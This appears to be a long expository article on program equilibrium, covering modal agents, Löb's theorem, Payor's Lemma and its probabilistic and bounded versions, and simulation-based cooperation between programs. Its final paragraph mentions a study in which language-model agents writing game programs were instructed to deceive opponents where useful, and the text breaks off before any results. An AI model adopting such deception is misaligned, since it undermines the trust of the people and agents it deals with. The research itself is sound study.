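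A willingness to accept second best also rewards the other person for refusing. If Ana will try south next, Ben gets 3 by refusing north but only 2 by going there. If Ana reasons the same way, they both refuse and get nothing. They can do better by accepting some waste. Suppose Ana accepts any outcome that gives Ben no more than the 2 he would get in the north, and Ben accepts any outcome that gives Ana no more than the 2 she would get in the south. They can then go to either site if the person who prefers it gives up 1 unit of benefit. Both get 2, and neither can get more by demanding more.

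### Modal agents in other games

The forum post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to arbitrary games. One of its examples is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second if they differ. Ordinary players are in equilibrium if each chooses heads or tails with equal probability. But if the players submit modal agents, the game has no equilibrium, even if they choose those agents at random.

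To see why, we can work out a match on a chain of worlds where each world sees all the worlds below it. As we move up the chain, a boxed sentence can change from true to false but never back, because each world sees everything the previous one saw. A modal agent's rule contains finitely many boxes, so its action changes only finitely many times and then stays the same.

An opponent can exploit this. At each world it takes the action that would have won at the world below, and after N steps it keeps its current action. For any finite list of agents, it beats all of them if N is large enough. There are only countably many modal agents, so if a player chooses among them at random, some finite list contains the chosen agent with probability as close to 1 as we like. Whatever strategy one player uses, the other therefore has a reply that almost always wins. In an equilibrium both would have to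 win almost always, which is impossible, so there is no equilibrium.

If the agents themselves can choose their actions at random, every finite game again has an equilibrium, because the players can submit agents that play an equilibrium of the original game. If another arrangement would be better for some players and worse for none, agents can use Löb's theorem to reach it. Each agent plays its part in the new arrangement if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the original equilibrium. But the better arrangement has to be written into the agents' rules beforehand, just as E is written into the rules of Critch's agents.

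Sometimes no arrangement satisfies every possible group. In another of the post's examples, three pirates each propose a way of dividing ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if two pirates propose it. Whatever the pirates plan, some pair can do better by agreeing on a division that gives the third nothing. Readable code makes it easier for each pair to coordinate, but it does not determine which pair will.

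The post also considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoff for defecting alone is so high that both players would rather toss a fair coin to decide who exploits whom than both cooperate. Modal agents can achieve the coin toss's average payoff in equilibrium, even though the players choose their agents independently. This requires agents of unlimited *rank*, meaning that there is no limit on how many layers of tests against other programs the agents may use. The author leaves open whether every game with randomising agents has an equilibrium that no other arrangement improves on for everyone.

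### Charging for complexity

So far, checking the opponent's code has not reduced a player's payoff. Suppose now that a player loses 0.1 for each level of *depth* in its program. A program's depth is the greatest number of boxes nested inside one another in its rule or in the rule of any program it consults. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0, FairBot has depth 1, and PrudentBot has depth 2, because its test against DefectBot has the assumption ¬□⊥ inside a box.

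In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, two FairBots are then no longer in equilibrium, because CooperateBot gets the same 3 against FairBot and avoids the charge. DefectBot is the best reply to both CooperateBot and itself. Among these four programs, the only equilibrium without randomising is for both players to submit DefectBot.

There is also a good equilibrium in which both players randomise, choosing FairBot 85 per cent of the time, CooperateBot 10 per cent and PrudentBot 5 per cent. The middle columns below show each program's payoff before the charge.

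| Program | Charge | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Average after charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.9 |
| FairBot | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| PrudentBot | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

The average of 2.9 is what two FairBots would get after the charge. CooperateBot avoids the charge because it does no checking, and PrudentBot makes up for its higher charge by exploiting CooperateBot. For a charge of ε per level, the shares are ε for CooperateBot, ε/2 for PrudentBot and the rest for FairBot. DefectBot gets 2+2ε and the others get 3−ε, so the mixture is stable against DefectBot as long as ε is at most one third.

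No other modal agent does better against this mixture. PrudentBot gets the most any program can get from these three opponents, so a better program would have to get the same payoff with less depth. But a program of depth 1 cannot both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. Its boxes stop distinguishing the two after one step up the chain of worlds, and at the bottom of the chain FairBot cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does.

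This penalty depends on how a rule is written as well as on what the program does. The Payor-style FairBot behaves exactly like the original, but its rule has one box inside another, so its penalty would be 0.2 instead of 0.1 and no player would choose it. If the penalty were based on the length of the proof a program has to find, the Payor-style rule might have the smaller one.

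## Does it still work when the agents are uncertain?

In most groups that need to cooperate, the members cannot prove anything about one another. Ana may know Ben and Carla well enough to be nearly sure how they will act, but she has no code to read. Much of the interest in Payor's Lemma comes from the hope that it also works for agents like her.

Let p(x) be the probability an agent assigns to x, and let □x now mean that p(x) exceeds a fixed threshold c between 0 and 1. We use c = 0.9 from here on, so □x means that the agent is more than 90 per cent sure of x. The proof system can now also prove sentences about p.

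### Why Löb's theorem fails

Distributivity is the first property to fail when agents are uncertain. Suppose Ana gives probability 0.82 to Ben and Carla both paying, 0.09 to Ben paying alone and 0.09 to neither paying. She is 91 per cent sure that Ben pays (x) and that if Ben pays, so does Carla (x→y), but only 82 per cent sure that Carla pays (y). If believing something means being at least 90 per cent sure of it, Ana believes x and x→y without believing y.

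y can be false only if x is false or x→y is false. If the probability that x is false and the probability that x→y is false are both below 0.1, then y has a probability above 0.8. For a threshold c, *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* gives the bound as 2c−1. Every further step of this kind lowers the bound by another 0.1, so after nine steps the guaranteed bound is zero. The proof of Löb's theorem uses distributivity twice, and each use weakens the belief that the next line depends on.

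Löb's theorem is false for this reading of the box, so a different proof would not help. Suppose that Carla provably refuses to pay, and let E again be "all three pay". A sensible probability gives 0 to anything the system refutes, so the system proves p(E) = 0 and therefore ¬□E. It then proves □E→E, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, but the conclusion, E, is false.

Demski sees an advantage and a disadvantage in this failure. A probabilistic agent can have trust in x without already believing x, but the failure also appeared to rule out a probabilistic version of cooperation by Löb's theorem.

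### A weaker form of distributivity

In March 2023, Demski showed that Payor's Lemma needs less. He makes two assumptions about p, for all sentences a and b:

1. If ⊢ a, then ⊢ p(a) = 1.
2. If ⊢ a→b, then ⊢ p(a) ≤ p(b).

The first gives necessitation, since a probability of 1 exceeds the threshold. The second gives *weak distributivity*: if ⊢ a→b, then ⊢ □a→□b. The conditional has to be proved here, whereas ordinary distributivity requires only that the agent believe it. When a→b is proved, b is at least as probable as a, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

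The six-step proof of the lemma then works as before, except that the second step, ⊢ □x→□(□x→x), which was the only one that needed distributivity, now uses weak distributivity. This is enough because x implies □x→x, and an agent that is 91 per cent sure of x must be at least 91 per cent sure of anything that follows from it. The proof does not depend on the value of c.

### Are the two assumptions consistent?

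Demski introduced the result with the words "too good to be true?" and asked readers to check his mathematics. He doubted the assumptions more than the six steps of the proof. The assumptions are trivially consistent, because they hold if every sentence gets probability 1. They also hold if p(x) is 1 when PA proves x and 0 otherwise, which reduces the result to the original lemma. But neither assignment is a probability in the usual sense.

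Demski therefore lists two further axioms that a real probability should satisfy. The first is that if ⊢ ¬a, then ⊢ p(a) = 0. The second is that p(a) + p(b) = p(a ∧ b) + p(a ∨ b) for all a and b. He did not know whether all four axioms are consistent together. Since p appears in the language it measures, the language contains sentences like the *probabilistic liar*, which is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 0.5. Such sentences have made many plausible-looking theories of truth inconsistent.

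*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) contains an answer in its study of RKf, a system in which an agent assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. RKf combines a theory of the rational numbers, including Peano's axioms, with the ordinary rules for finitely additive probability and the rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1.

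All four of Demski's axioms hold in RKf. Two of them, his first assumption and the rule for "and" and "or", are among RKf's principles. Cieśliński and colleagues prove in RKf that if a→b has probability 1, then b is at least as probable as a. Together with the first assumption, this gives his second assumption. The rule for refuted sentences follows because p(¬a) = 1−p(a).

RKf is consistent, and all its theorems are true when its numbers are interpreted as the ordinary ones. So the probabilistic lemma holds in at least one consistent system with the usual laws of finite probability. The model used to prove this gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. Weighted averages of such assignments also satisfy the axioms, so intermediate probabilities are possible.

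The result does not extend well to infinite sums. Cieśliński and colleagues also consider a system in which the probability of "some number has this property" is the limit of the probabilities for longer and longer finite lists of numbers. That system is consistent but *ω-inconsistent*, meaning that it proves some number has a certain property but also proves, for each particular number, that it doesn't. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction. Neither Demski's axioms nor the lemma requires infinite sums.

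RKf also severely limits what an agent may assume about its own beliefs. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that RKf becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that whatever has probability 1 has probability 1 of having probability 1. The same holds for a threshold of 0.9. If □x means "the agent is more than 90 per cent sure of x", then adding □x→□□x as an axiom for every x leads to a contradiction, by way of a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to ¬□λ.

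1. Suppose □λ. Then p(λ) > 0.9, and by the axiom, p(□λ) > 0.9.
2. But λ and □λ provably exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The supposition is therefore false, and the system proves ¬□λ.
3. This is equivalent to λ, so the system proves λ, and by necessitation it proves □λ. That is a contradiction.

The lemma still holds for probabilistic agents because it does not use the iteration principle. A commenter on *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* noticed that only the argument against exploitation still uses that principle. The proof of cooperation therefore still applies to these agents, but a standard proof that they can't be exploited no longer does.

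The forum discussion does not seem to reflect the answer from RKf. LessWrong's entry on the lemma, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic generalisation as possible, with the qualifier "if it works out".

### Kumar's argument

Yudhister Kumar, whom Demski mentored during a 2023 research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to settle the consistency question another way. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (November 2023), he tried to derive the lemma's two rules in a logic already known to be consistent.

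Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had proposed that logic after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which states that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. Write prob(x) for the probability that an agent actually gives to x, and keep p(x) for the agent's own term for that number. Their *reflection principle* relates the two, for all rational numbers a and b:

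if a < prob(x) < b, then prob(a < p(x) < b) = 1.

The agent is thus certain of its own probabilities to any finite number of decimal places, but need not be certain of their exact values. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how this margin avoids paradox. The sentence λ is true exactly when p(λ) is at most 0.9. If prob(λ) were below 0.9, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of λ, which would make prob(λ) equal to 1. If prob(λ) were above 0.9, the agent would be certain that λ is false, which would make prob(λ) equal to 0. So prob(λ) must be exactly 0.9, and the principle then lets the agent be unsure whether its probability is above 0.9.

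A fixed-point theorem shows that probabilities obeying the principle exist. But the agent cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the principle, because that leads to a contradiction.

To extend the lemma to uncertain agents, Kumar adds a condition he calls syntactic-probabilistic correspondence, under which a sentence has probability 1 if and only if the underlying theory proves it. He needs this to get from "the agent is certain of □x" to "⊢ □x", the last step in his derivation of necessitation.

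Demski objected in the comments that the correspondence is false. His counterexample is a sentence G that is equivalent to p(G) < 1.

- If prob(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain that p(G) < 1, and so certain of G. Hence prob(G) = 1.
- Since prob(G) is 1, G is false.
- The theory cannot prove G either. If it did, necessitation would give ⊢ p(G) = 1, which refutes G.

The agent is therefore certain of a sentence that is neither true nor provable. In October 2024, Kumar called his post's framing "somewhat confused" in an added note and asked readers not to take it literally, though he stands by some of its core intuitions.

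Replacing "provable" with "certain" throughout saves part of the argument. Suppose an agent obeys the reflection principle and is certain of □(□x→x)→x. If prob(x) is below 0.9, the agent is certain that □x is false, and therefore that □x→x is true. If prob(x) is above 0.9, the agent is at least as sure of □x→x, which is weaker than x. Either way, prob(□x→x) exceeds 0.9, so the agent is certain of □(□x→x), and therefore of x. If prob(x) is exactly 0.9, the argument also needs the assumption that the agent is certain it never gives x a higher probability than □x→x. Kumar's derivation of weak distributivity omits this case.

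This version yields certainty, whereas Demski's version yields a proof in a system like RKf. The example of G shows that certainty can be mistaken.

### Different thresholds

Kumar's group theorem does not depend on the disputed correspondence, because it follows from Demski's two assumptions. Suppose that Ana acts when she is more than 70 per cent sure, Ben when he is more than 80 per cent sure and Carla when she is more than 90 per cent sure. Kumar takes the highest threshold, 0.9, for the sentence they all consider. With □ₜ for "has a probability above t", the rules are:

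- □₀.₇(□₀.₉E→E)→A
- □₀.₈(□₀.₉E→E)→B
- □₀.₉(□₀.₉E→E)→C

If □₀.₉E→E has a probability above 0.9, it exceeds all three thresholds and everyone pays. That is the lemma's hypothesis, so ⊢ E.

This proof treats the three neighbours as sharing one set of probabilities, although Kumar introduces a separate set for each. Critch's joint box extends the proof to separate sets. Let □ₑx mean that each of the three gives x a probability above 0.9. If each neighbour's probabilities satisfy Demski's assumptions, the joint box obeys necessitation and weak distributivity, and the same argument works with □ₑ in place of □₀.₉. The neighbours can therefore disagree about the weather, the price of timber and much else, but they must share a proof system that establishes all three rules and the basic laws of one another's probabilities.

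### Members who might not follow through

So far, only the neighbours' beliefs have been uncertain, and each neighbour has been certain to pay when their condition holds. A commenter on Kumar's post considered neighbours who only probably pay. Let W be the sentence "p(E) exceeds w", where w is a number to be determined. Suppose the system proves that if the neighbours trust W, meaning □(□W→W), then each of them pays with a probability above 0.9.

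Each then fails to pay with a probability below 0.1, so at least one fails with a probability below 0.3, and all three pay with a probability above 0.7. With w = 0.7, trust in W implies W, and Payor's Lemma gives ⊢ W, which means the system proves that the group succeeds with a probability above 0.7.

The bound does not assume that the neighbours' failures are independent. The table compares it with the probability of success if they are.

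| Each member pays with probability | Guaranteed probability that all three pay | If their failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.857 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.729 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.512 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.296 |

The zero in the last row cannot be improved. If exactly one of the three stays at home each time, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each pays two thirds of the time but the bridge is never funded.

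Larger groups need more reliable members. With ten people who each pay with probability 0.9, the guaranteed minimum probability that all ten pay is zero. Hume's thousand villagers would each have to be 99.99 per cent reliable for the group to be at least 90 per cent sure of draining their meadow.

Ana's own decision depends on whether the other two pay, and the probability of that is at least 0.8. In the stag hunt described at the start, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that the others cooperate exceeds 0.75. Three neighbours who are each 90 per cent reliable meet that threshold, even though the lower bound for all three paying is only 0.7.

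But the conclusion is about the probability the agents assign to E. Demski points out in reply that if PA proves E, we expect E to happen because we think PA is accurate about such matters. If the system proves only that p(E) exceeds 0.7, we should expect cooperation only to the extent that p is accurate. Demski's two assumptions do not ensure that it is. They allow an agent that assigns probability 1 to every sentence, and such an agent is sure of success even if nobody ever pays.

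We also cannot add an axiom that whatever the agent is certain of is true, because, as Cieśliński and colleagues recall, it contradicts necessitation. With the axiom, p(G) = 1 would imply G, which means p(G) < 1. The system would therefore prove p(G) < 1, which is G, and necessitation would then give p(G) = 1, a contradiction.

### A known defector

Now suppose that the neighbours follow Critch's rule with the new box, so that Ana pays if □(□E→E), and that Carla openly refuses.

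1. The system proves ¬E, so it proves p(E) = 0.
2. It therefore proves ¬□E, and hence □E→E.
3. By necessitation, it proves □(□E→E).
4. By Ana's rule, she pays, and so does Ben.

Each of the three neighbours loses 100 on a bridge that they are certain will not be repaired. Ana's trust here amounts to justified confidence that she does not believe a falsehood. Adding an "only if" half to her rule would not help, because the condition for paying is met. The fix that protected agents with unequal proof systems would not help either, because all three neighbours are equally certain that E is false.

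Probability and provability differ at step 2. Agents that rely on PA kept their money only because PA cannot prove ¬□E. The defector exploits the freedom to trust oneself about x without believing x, which Demski counts as an advantage of probability.

Carla need not be open about it. Suppose Ana obeys the reflection principle and gives E a probability of 0.5. She is certain that she does not believe E, so she is certain of □E→E, and she pays under her rule. With the bridge worth 150 to her and a share costing 100, she expects to lose 25. The saved version of Kumar's argument showed that trust holds whether prob(E) is above or below 0.9. Critch's rule is therefore almost the same as paying unconditionally for such an agent, much as it is for agents with KD45 beliefs.

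The rules require the probability that the group is *reliable* to exceed every member's threshold, and that probability is 1 when success is known to be impossible. They therefore do not support Kumar's interpretation of his theorem as formalising the strategy of cooperating only if there are no defectors, or his claim that cooperation occurs when the evidence for it exceeds every member's threshold.

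### Conditions that restore safety

The obvious repair is to make Ana pay only if she also believes E. Since □E implies trust, her rule then reduces to "pay exactly when □E". She refuses to pay alongside a known defector, and pays only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that everyone will pay.

If all three neighbours use this rule, E is equivalent to □E, so E amounts to "this sentence is probably true". *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* examines sentences of this kind. Two outcomes fit the equivalence equally well. Either the neighbours are sure of success and all pay, or they are sure of failure and nobody pays. Löb's theorem ruled out the second outcome for FairBot, but it cannot be used here. The neighbours again face a stag hunt, where each needs some other reason to expect the rest to pay.

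Under a milder rule, Ana would pay if she has trust and is at most 90 per cent sure that the plan will fail. This rule has the same difficulty, as does any rule that depends only on beliefs about E and provably makes Ana refuse when E is refuted. If we could prove that everyone pays using only the fact that everyone follows such a rule, we could replace E with a contradiction throughout the proof. Its starting point, "E holds exactly when the rule's condition is met", would still be provable, because the condition provably fails for a contradiction. The proof would then establish the contradiction.

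The result is worse still if Ana refuses whenever the system *proves* that the plan will fail. The system can then prove that if it proves ¬E, ¬E is true. By Löb's theorem for ordinary provability, it therefore proves ¬E, and the neighbours never pay.

A safe rule must therefore involve some sentence other than E. Payor's fifth construction, in which the members act on a shared mechanism X, provides one. With the new box, its rules are:

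- X↔□(□X→E)
- Ana, Ben and Carla each pay exactly when □X.

The earlier proof that everyone pays under these rules does not need distributivity, so it is valid in RKf. It also works for agents who obey the reflection principle if we read "provable" as "certain".

To see whether Ana is safe, suppose that she follows the rules and obeys the reflection principle, but the others may do anything. If she pays, prob(X) exceeds 0.9, and she is certain of □X. If prob(□X→E) were below 0.9, she would be certain that the condition for X fails, which contradicts her belief in X. So prob(□X→E) is at least 0.9, and since she is certain of □X, prob(E) is at least 0.9 too. Ana therefore pays only if she is at least 90 per cent sure that everyone will, and with the earlier bridge payoffs she then expects to gain at least 35.

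When Carla openly refuses, X reduces to □¬□X. If prob(X) were above 0.9, Ana would be certain that X fails, and if it were below 0.9, she would be certain that X holds. So prob(X) must be exactly 0.9, which does not exceed the threshold, and Ana keeps her money. The system cannot prove that she will, because a proof of ¬□X would make X true and she would then pay. Similarly, FairBot did refuse to cooperate with a defector, but PA could not prove that it would.

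That protection is weak in practice. Ana's probability for X is exactly at the threshold, and Kumar notes that no program can compute the kind of probabilities he uses. An approximation that was even slightly too high would make her pay for Carla's bridge.

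## Does it work for programs with limited computing power?

FairBot cannot run as an ordinary program, because it searches forever if there is no proof. Against DefectBot, for example, it would keep searching and never defect. A cleverer search cannot solve this in general, because no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it.

The obvious remedy is to limit the proof search. FairBot with limit k tries only strings of at most k characters and defects if none of them is a proof. There are finitely many such strings, so it always halts. But the limit can change what a program does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof is that short. It finds the proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters,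 or about 200,000 pages.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

□ₖx means "x has a proof of at most k characters". We count characters rather than lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. Applying each principle for the box can now require a larger k. A proof of x→y and a proof of x still combine into a proof of y, but its length is the sum of theirs plus a constant. The increase is larger for the iteration principle. If x has a proof of k characters, the system can prove that it does, but this second proof may be longer than the first. A *proof expansion function* describes how much longer it can be. In a well-designed system, the second proof should be at most a fixed number of times as long as the first.

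In the 2016 preprint *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for limits on computing power. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a revised version of the paper in 2019.

Bounded Löb's theorem applies to a statement p(k) about the number k and a computable length limit f(k) that grows fast enough. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

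For two FairBots, p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so the theorem's hypothesis holds. It follows that they cooperate once k is large enough.

How fast f(k) must grow depends on the number of digits in k, because a proof about a particular k has to include that number. In binary, a trillion takes only 40 digits. If proofs expand by a fixed multiple, f(k) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of the number of digits, so f(k) = k or even f(k) = √k is fast enough. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

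The result surprises most people. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science students and academics what would happen, roughly 95 per cent guessed that the search would reach its limit and both programs would defect.

The two programs need not be copies or have the same limit. Critch calls an agent *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, searching up to k plus an allowance G that depends on the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair agents cooperate if their limits are large enough and G grows fast enough. When proofs expand by a fixed multiple, an allowance slightly above six times the square of the code's length grows fast enough. For an opponent of 1,000 characters, that adds about six million characters to the limit.

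### Other rules and their outcomes

Critch, Dennis and Russell apply the theorem to several rules. The table shows what each program does against its own copy when the limit is large.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooperate only on proof that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) | both cooperate |
| Defect only on proof that the opponent defects | both defect |
| Cooperate only on proof of "if I cooperate, so does my opponent" | both cooperate |
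| Defect only on proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" | both defect |

The second program seems more generous than FairBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, yet it ends up in mutual defection. The paper concludes that institutions about to open their workings to inspection should first replace policies like the second program with policies like FairBot.

The third rule is Payor's first construction with a length limit, published a year before his post. No opponent can exploit it if the proof system is sound. When the program cooperates, it has proved a conditional, which soundness makes true. The "if" part is also true, so the opponent cooperates too. This argument doesn't need Löb's theorem or the iteration principle, and it works for any limit.

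The results extend to programs that act partly at random. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When the computing limits are large, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q−1, or q² if their random choices are independent. If q is 0.9, these lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.81.

A search through all strings takes time exponential in the length of the proof, so these programs would be too slow to be useful as written. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that two FairBots with a good search method could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, and they leave building them as an open problem.

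### An agreement for institutions

The authors looked for a proof of Löb's theorem without the auxiliary sentence ψ because they wanted an argument that two institutions could sign as a "cooperative affidavit". In their draft, each institution has inspected the other's policies, culture and staff, and the records show that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. The draft describes the affidavit as a self-fulfilling prediction that both will cooperate. Members of each institution can read it and learn that the other will cooperate, so both institutions cooperate. The authors admit that this is circular, but point out that bounded Löb's theorem makes some circular arguments valid. The proof they hope for would have the same form, starting with "This proof is a proof of C", where C is the sentence to be proved.

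Payor's Lemma makes it possible to write a non-circular affidavit for a pair of institutions with a different policy, if the records show that each will cooperate once it has verified that the pair is reliable.

1. If both institutions had verified that they will cooperate, they would also have verified that they are reliable.
2. By their policies, they would then cooperate. So they are reliable.
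3. Both can verify this from the records and the first two steps, so both cooperate.

This achieves the practical aim but leaves their conjecture open, because applying the lemma to institutions with the original policy still requires Löb's theorem.

### Payor's Lemma with a length limit

Suppose each neighbour searches through proofs of at most j characters and pays if one of them proves □ₖE→E, meaning that if E has a proof of at most k characters, then E is true. We can derive a bounded version of Payor's Lemma by counting characters in the six-line proof, with x in place of E.

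1. The system proves x→(□ₖx→x), which is a tautology.
2. A proof of x can therefore be extended to a proof of □ₖx→x by adding a few lines. Let c be the number of characters this takes. If x has a proof of at most k characters, □ₖx→x has one of at most k+c.
3. The hypothesis of the lemma is now □ⱼ(□ₖx→x)→x.
4. If j is at least k+c, steps 2 and 3 give □ₖx→x. Let n be the length of the whole proof up to this point.
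5. If j is also at least n, the agents' search covers this proof. The system can check the proof, so it proves □ⱼ(□ₖx→x).
6. By step 3, it proves x.

The search limit j must therefore exceed k by at least c, or the claim may not be provable by this route. It must also be at least n, or the agents will not find the proof.

The derivation assumes a system such as PA that can reason about programs and check its own proofs. The system should also write numbers in binary and allow abbreviations, so that a proof doesn't have to repeat the programs' code every time it mentions x. For a given x and k, c is constant. Across different values of k, c and n grow slowly with the number of digits in the limits, so for any k, a large enough j meets both conditions.

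Suppose, for example, that c is 2,000 and n is 300,000. Most of n comes from deriving the three neighbours' rules from their code. Both numbers change by a few characters as the limits change, but we can ignore this.

| k | j | Is j at least k+c? | Is j at least n? | Does the lemma show that all three pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | no | yes | no |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 | yes | yes | yes |
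| 100,000 | 150,000 | yes | no | no |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, a million-character proof of E might produce a proof of the claim that is 2,000 characters too long for the search. In the third row, the claim has a proof, but nobody searches far enough to find it. The neighbours can have different values of j if each meets both conditions, but they must use the same k because it is part of the claim.

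Critch's proof of bounded Löb's theorem coordinates three limits: one for proofs of ψ, a larger one for proofs that ψ has such a proof, and a still larger one for proofs of p(k). The bounded lemma doesn't need ψ or an iteration principle, so its two conditions don't involve the proof expansion function.

### Limits and defectors

A length limit makes the rule less safe. Payor remarked that an agent cannot prove that E is unprovable but might prove that E has no *short* proof. Suppose Carla openly refuses to pay. If Ana can prove within her limit j that E has no proof of at most k characters, she has also proved □ₖE→E, and her rule makes her pay even though Carla won't.

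Ana could prove that E has no short proof by listing every string of up to k characters and checking that none is a proof of E. With 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of length 10, so an exhaustive check is infeasible unless k is tiny. But cleverer proofs can be much shorter. A small k makes the conditions for cooperation easier to meet, but it also makes it easier for Ana to prove that E has no short proof. She is better off with a large k and a j only slightly above k+c.

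Even then, the earlier safety argument does not apply. Bounded Löb's theorem would protect Ana if the proof she found were several times shorter than k, but to cooperate by the lemma she must accept proofs longer than k.

Payor's fifth construction, which also protected uncertain agents, avoids this conflict. The shared mechanism X activates exactly when it finds a proof of □ₖX→E that is at most j characters long. Each neighbour pays exactly when they find a proof, at most k characters long, that X activates.

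If all three follow the rule, □ₖX→E follows from their code, so X activates once j is large enough to cover that proof. The neighbours must then prove that X activates, which they can do by checking the proof X found. If that proof has 200,000 characters and checking it inside the system takes five times as many, k must be about a million.

Suppose that only Ana follows the rule, and that she pays. She has found a proof that X activates, so if the system is sound, X does activate. This means X has found a proof of □ₖX→E, which must also be true. Ana's proof makes □ₖX true, so E is true and everyone pays. This holds whatever the two limits are.

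### Cooperation by simulation

Programs that run each other can also avoid the endless regress if they sometimes cooperate without running the other program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) studies the ε-grounded FairBot, a program Oesterheld had proposed earlier. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the resulting move.

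When two such programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, the chain takes about 100 runs on average and has under a 1 per cent chance of lasting beyond 500. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the one after it, so both players cooperate.

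Outright cooperation lowers the program's payoff against a defector. With the payoffs used earlier, DefectBot gets 2+2ε on average against this program. If ε is at most one half, that is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoff from defecting is lower, ε can be as high as two thirds.

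He also shows that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot. Let P be "FairBot cooperates" and Q be "the simulator cooperates".

1. If FairBot cooperates, the simulator does too, either outright or by copying. So ⊢ P→Q.
2. If Q is provable, FairBot cooperates. So ⊢ □Q→P.
3. Together these give ⊢ □Q→Q, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ Q. FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

A program that cooperates if it finds a proof of P→Q has an easier task, because P→Q follows directly from the simulator's code. The Payor-style FairBot, which looks for a proof of □P→Q, also doesn't need Löb's theorem. Since ⊢ P→Q, if P is provable then so is Q, and therefore so is □P→Q. By the program's rule, P is then true, and so is Q. This proves □P→Q, so the program cooperates.

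PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1−ε, PrudentBot and the simulator cooperate. Any pairing of FairBot, the conditional version, this PrudentBot and the simulator is then a cooperative equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld adds that none of these robust approaches reproduces Tennenholtz's general result for games with more than two players.

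Researchers disagree about whether simulation or proof search is faster. Critch, Dennis and Russell cite Oesterheld's earlier argument that simulation needs less computation, but reply that a proof search can be faster if it tries the most useful hypotheses first. Filan objects that simulation is wasteful when ε is small, since the programs call each other about 1/ε times, while the time needed for a Löb-style proof does not depend on ε. Oesterheld answers that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the calls.

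### Tournaments and language models

Programmers have had trouble using their opponents' code in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts that in a 2013 tournament for the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, code analysis proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. Filan entered another tournament, which limited program length and disqualified slow programs. Many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a certain string of characters. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament whose winner, he thinks, contained the words that other programs checked for but defected anyway.

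Large language models can read code, which offers another way to understand an opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 per cent when they replaced all names with meaningless strings. Random strategies were harder to predict. Newer models may do better, but an agent that is wrong about one opponent in eight lacks the protection that FairBot gets from a sound proof system.

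In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two agents played ten matches and could rewrite their code between matches after reading the opponent's previous version. The researchers told agents to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception, or to deceive where useful, and ran each pairing ten times. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins.

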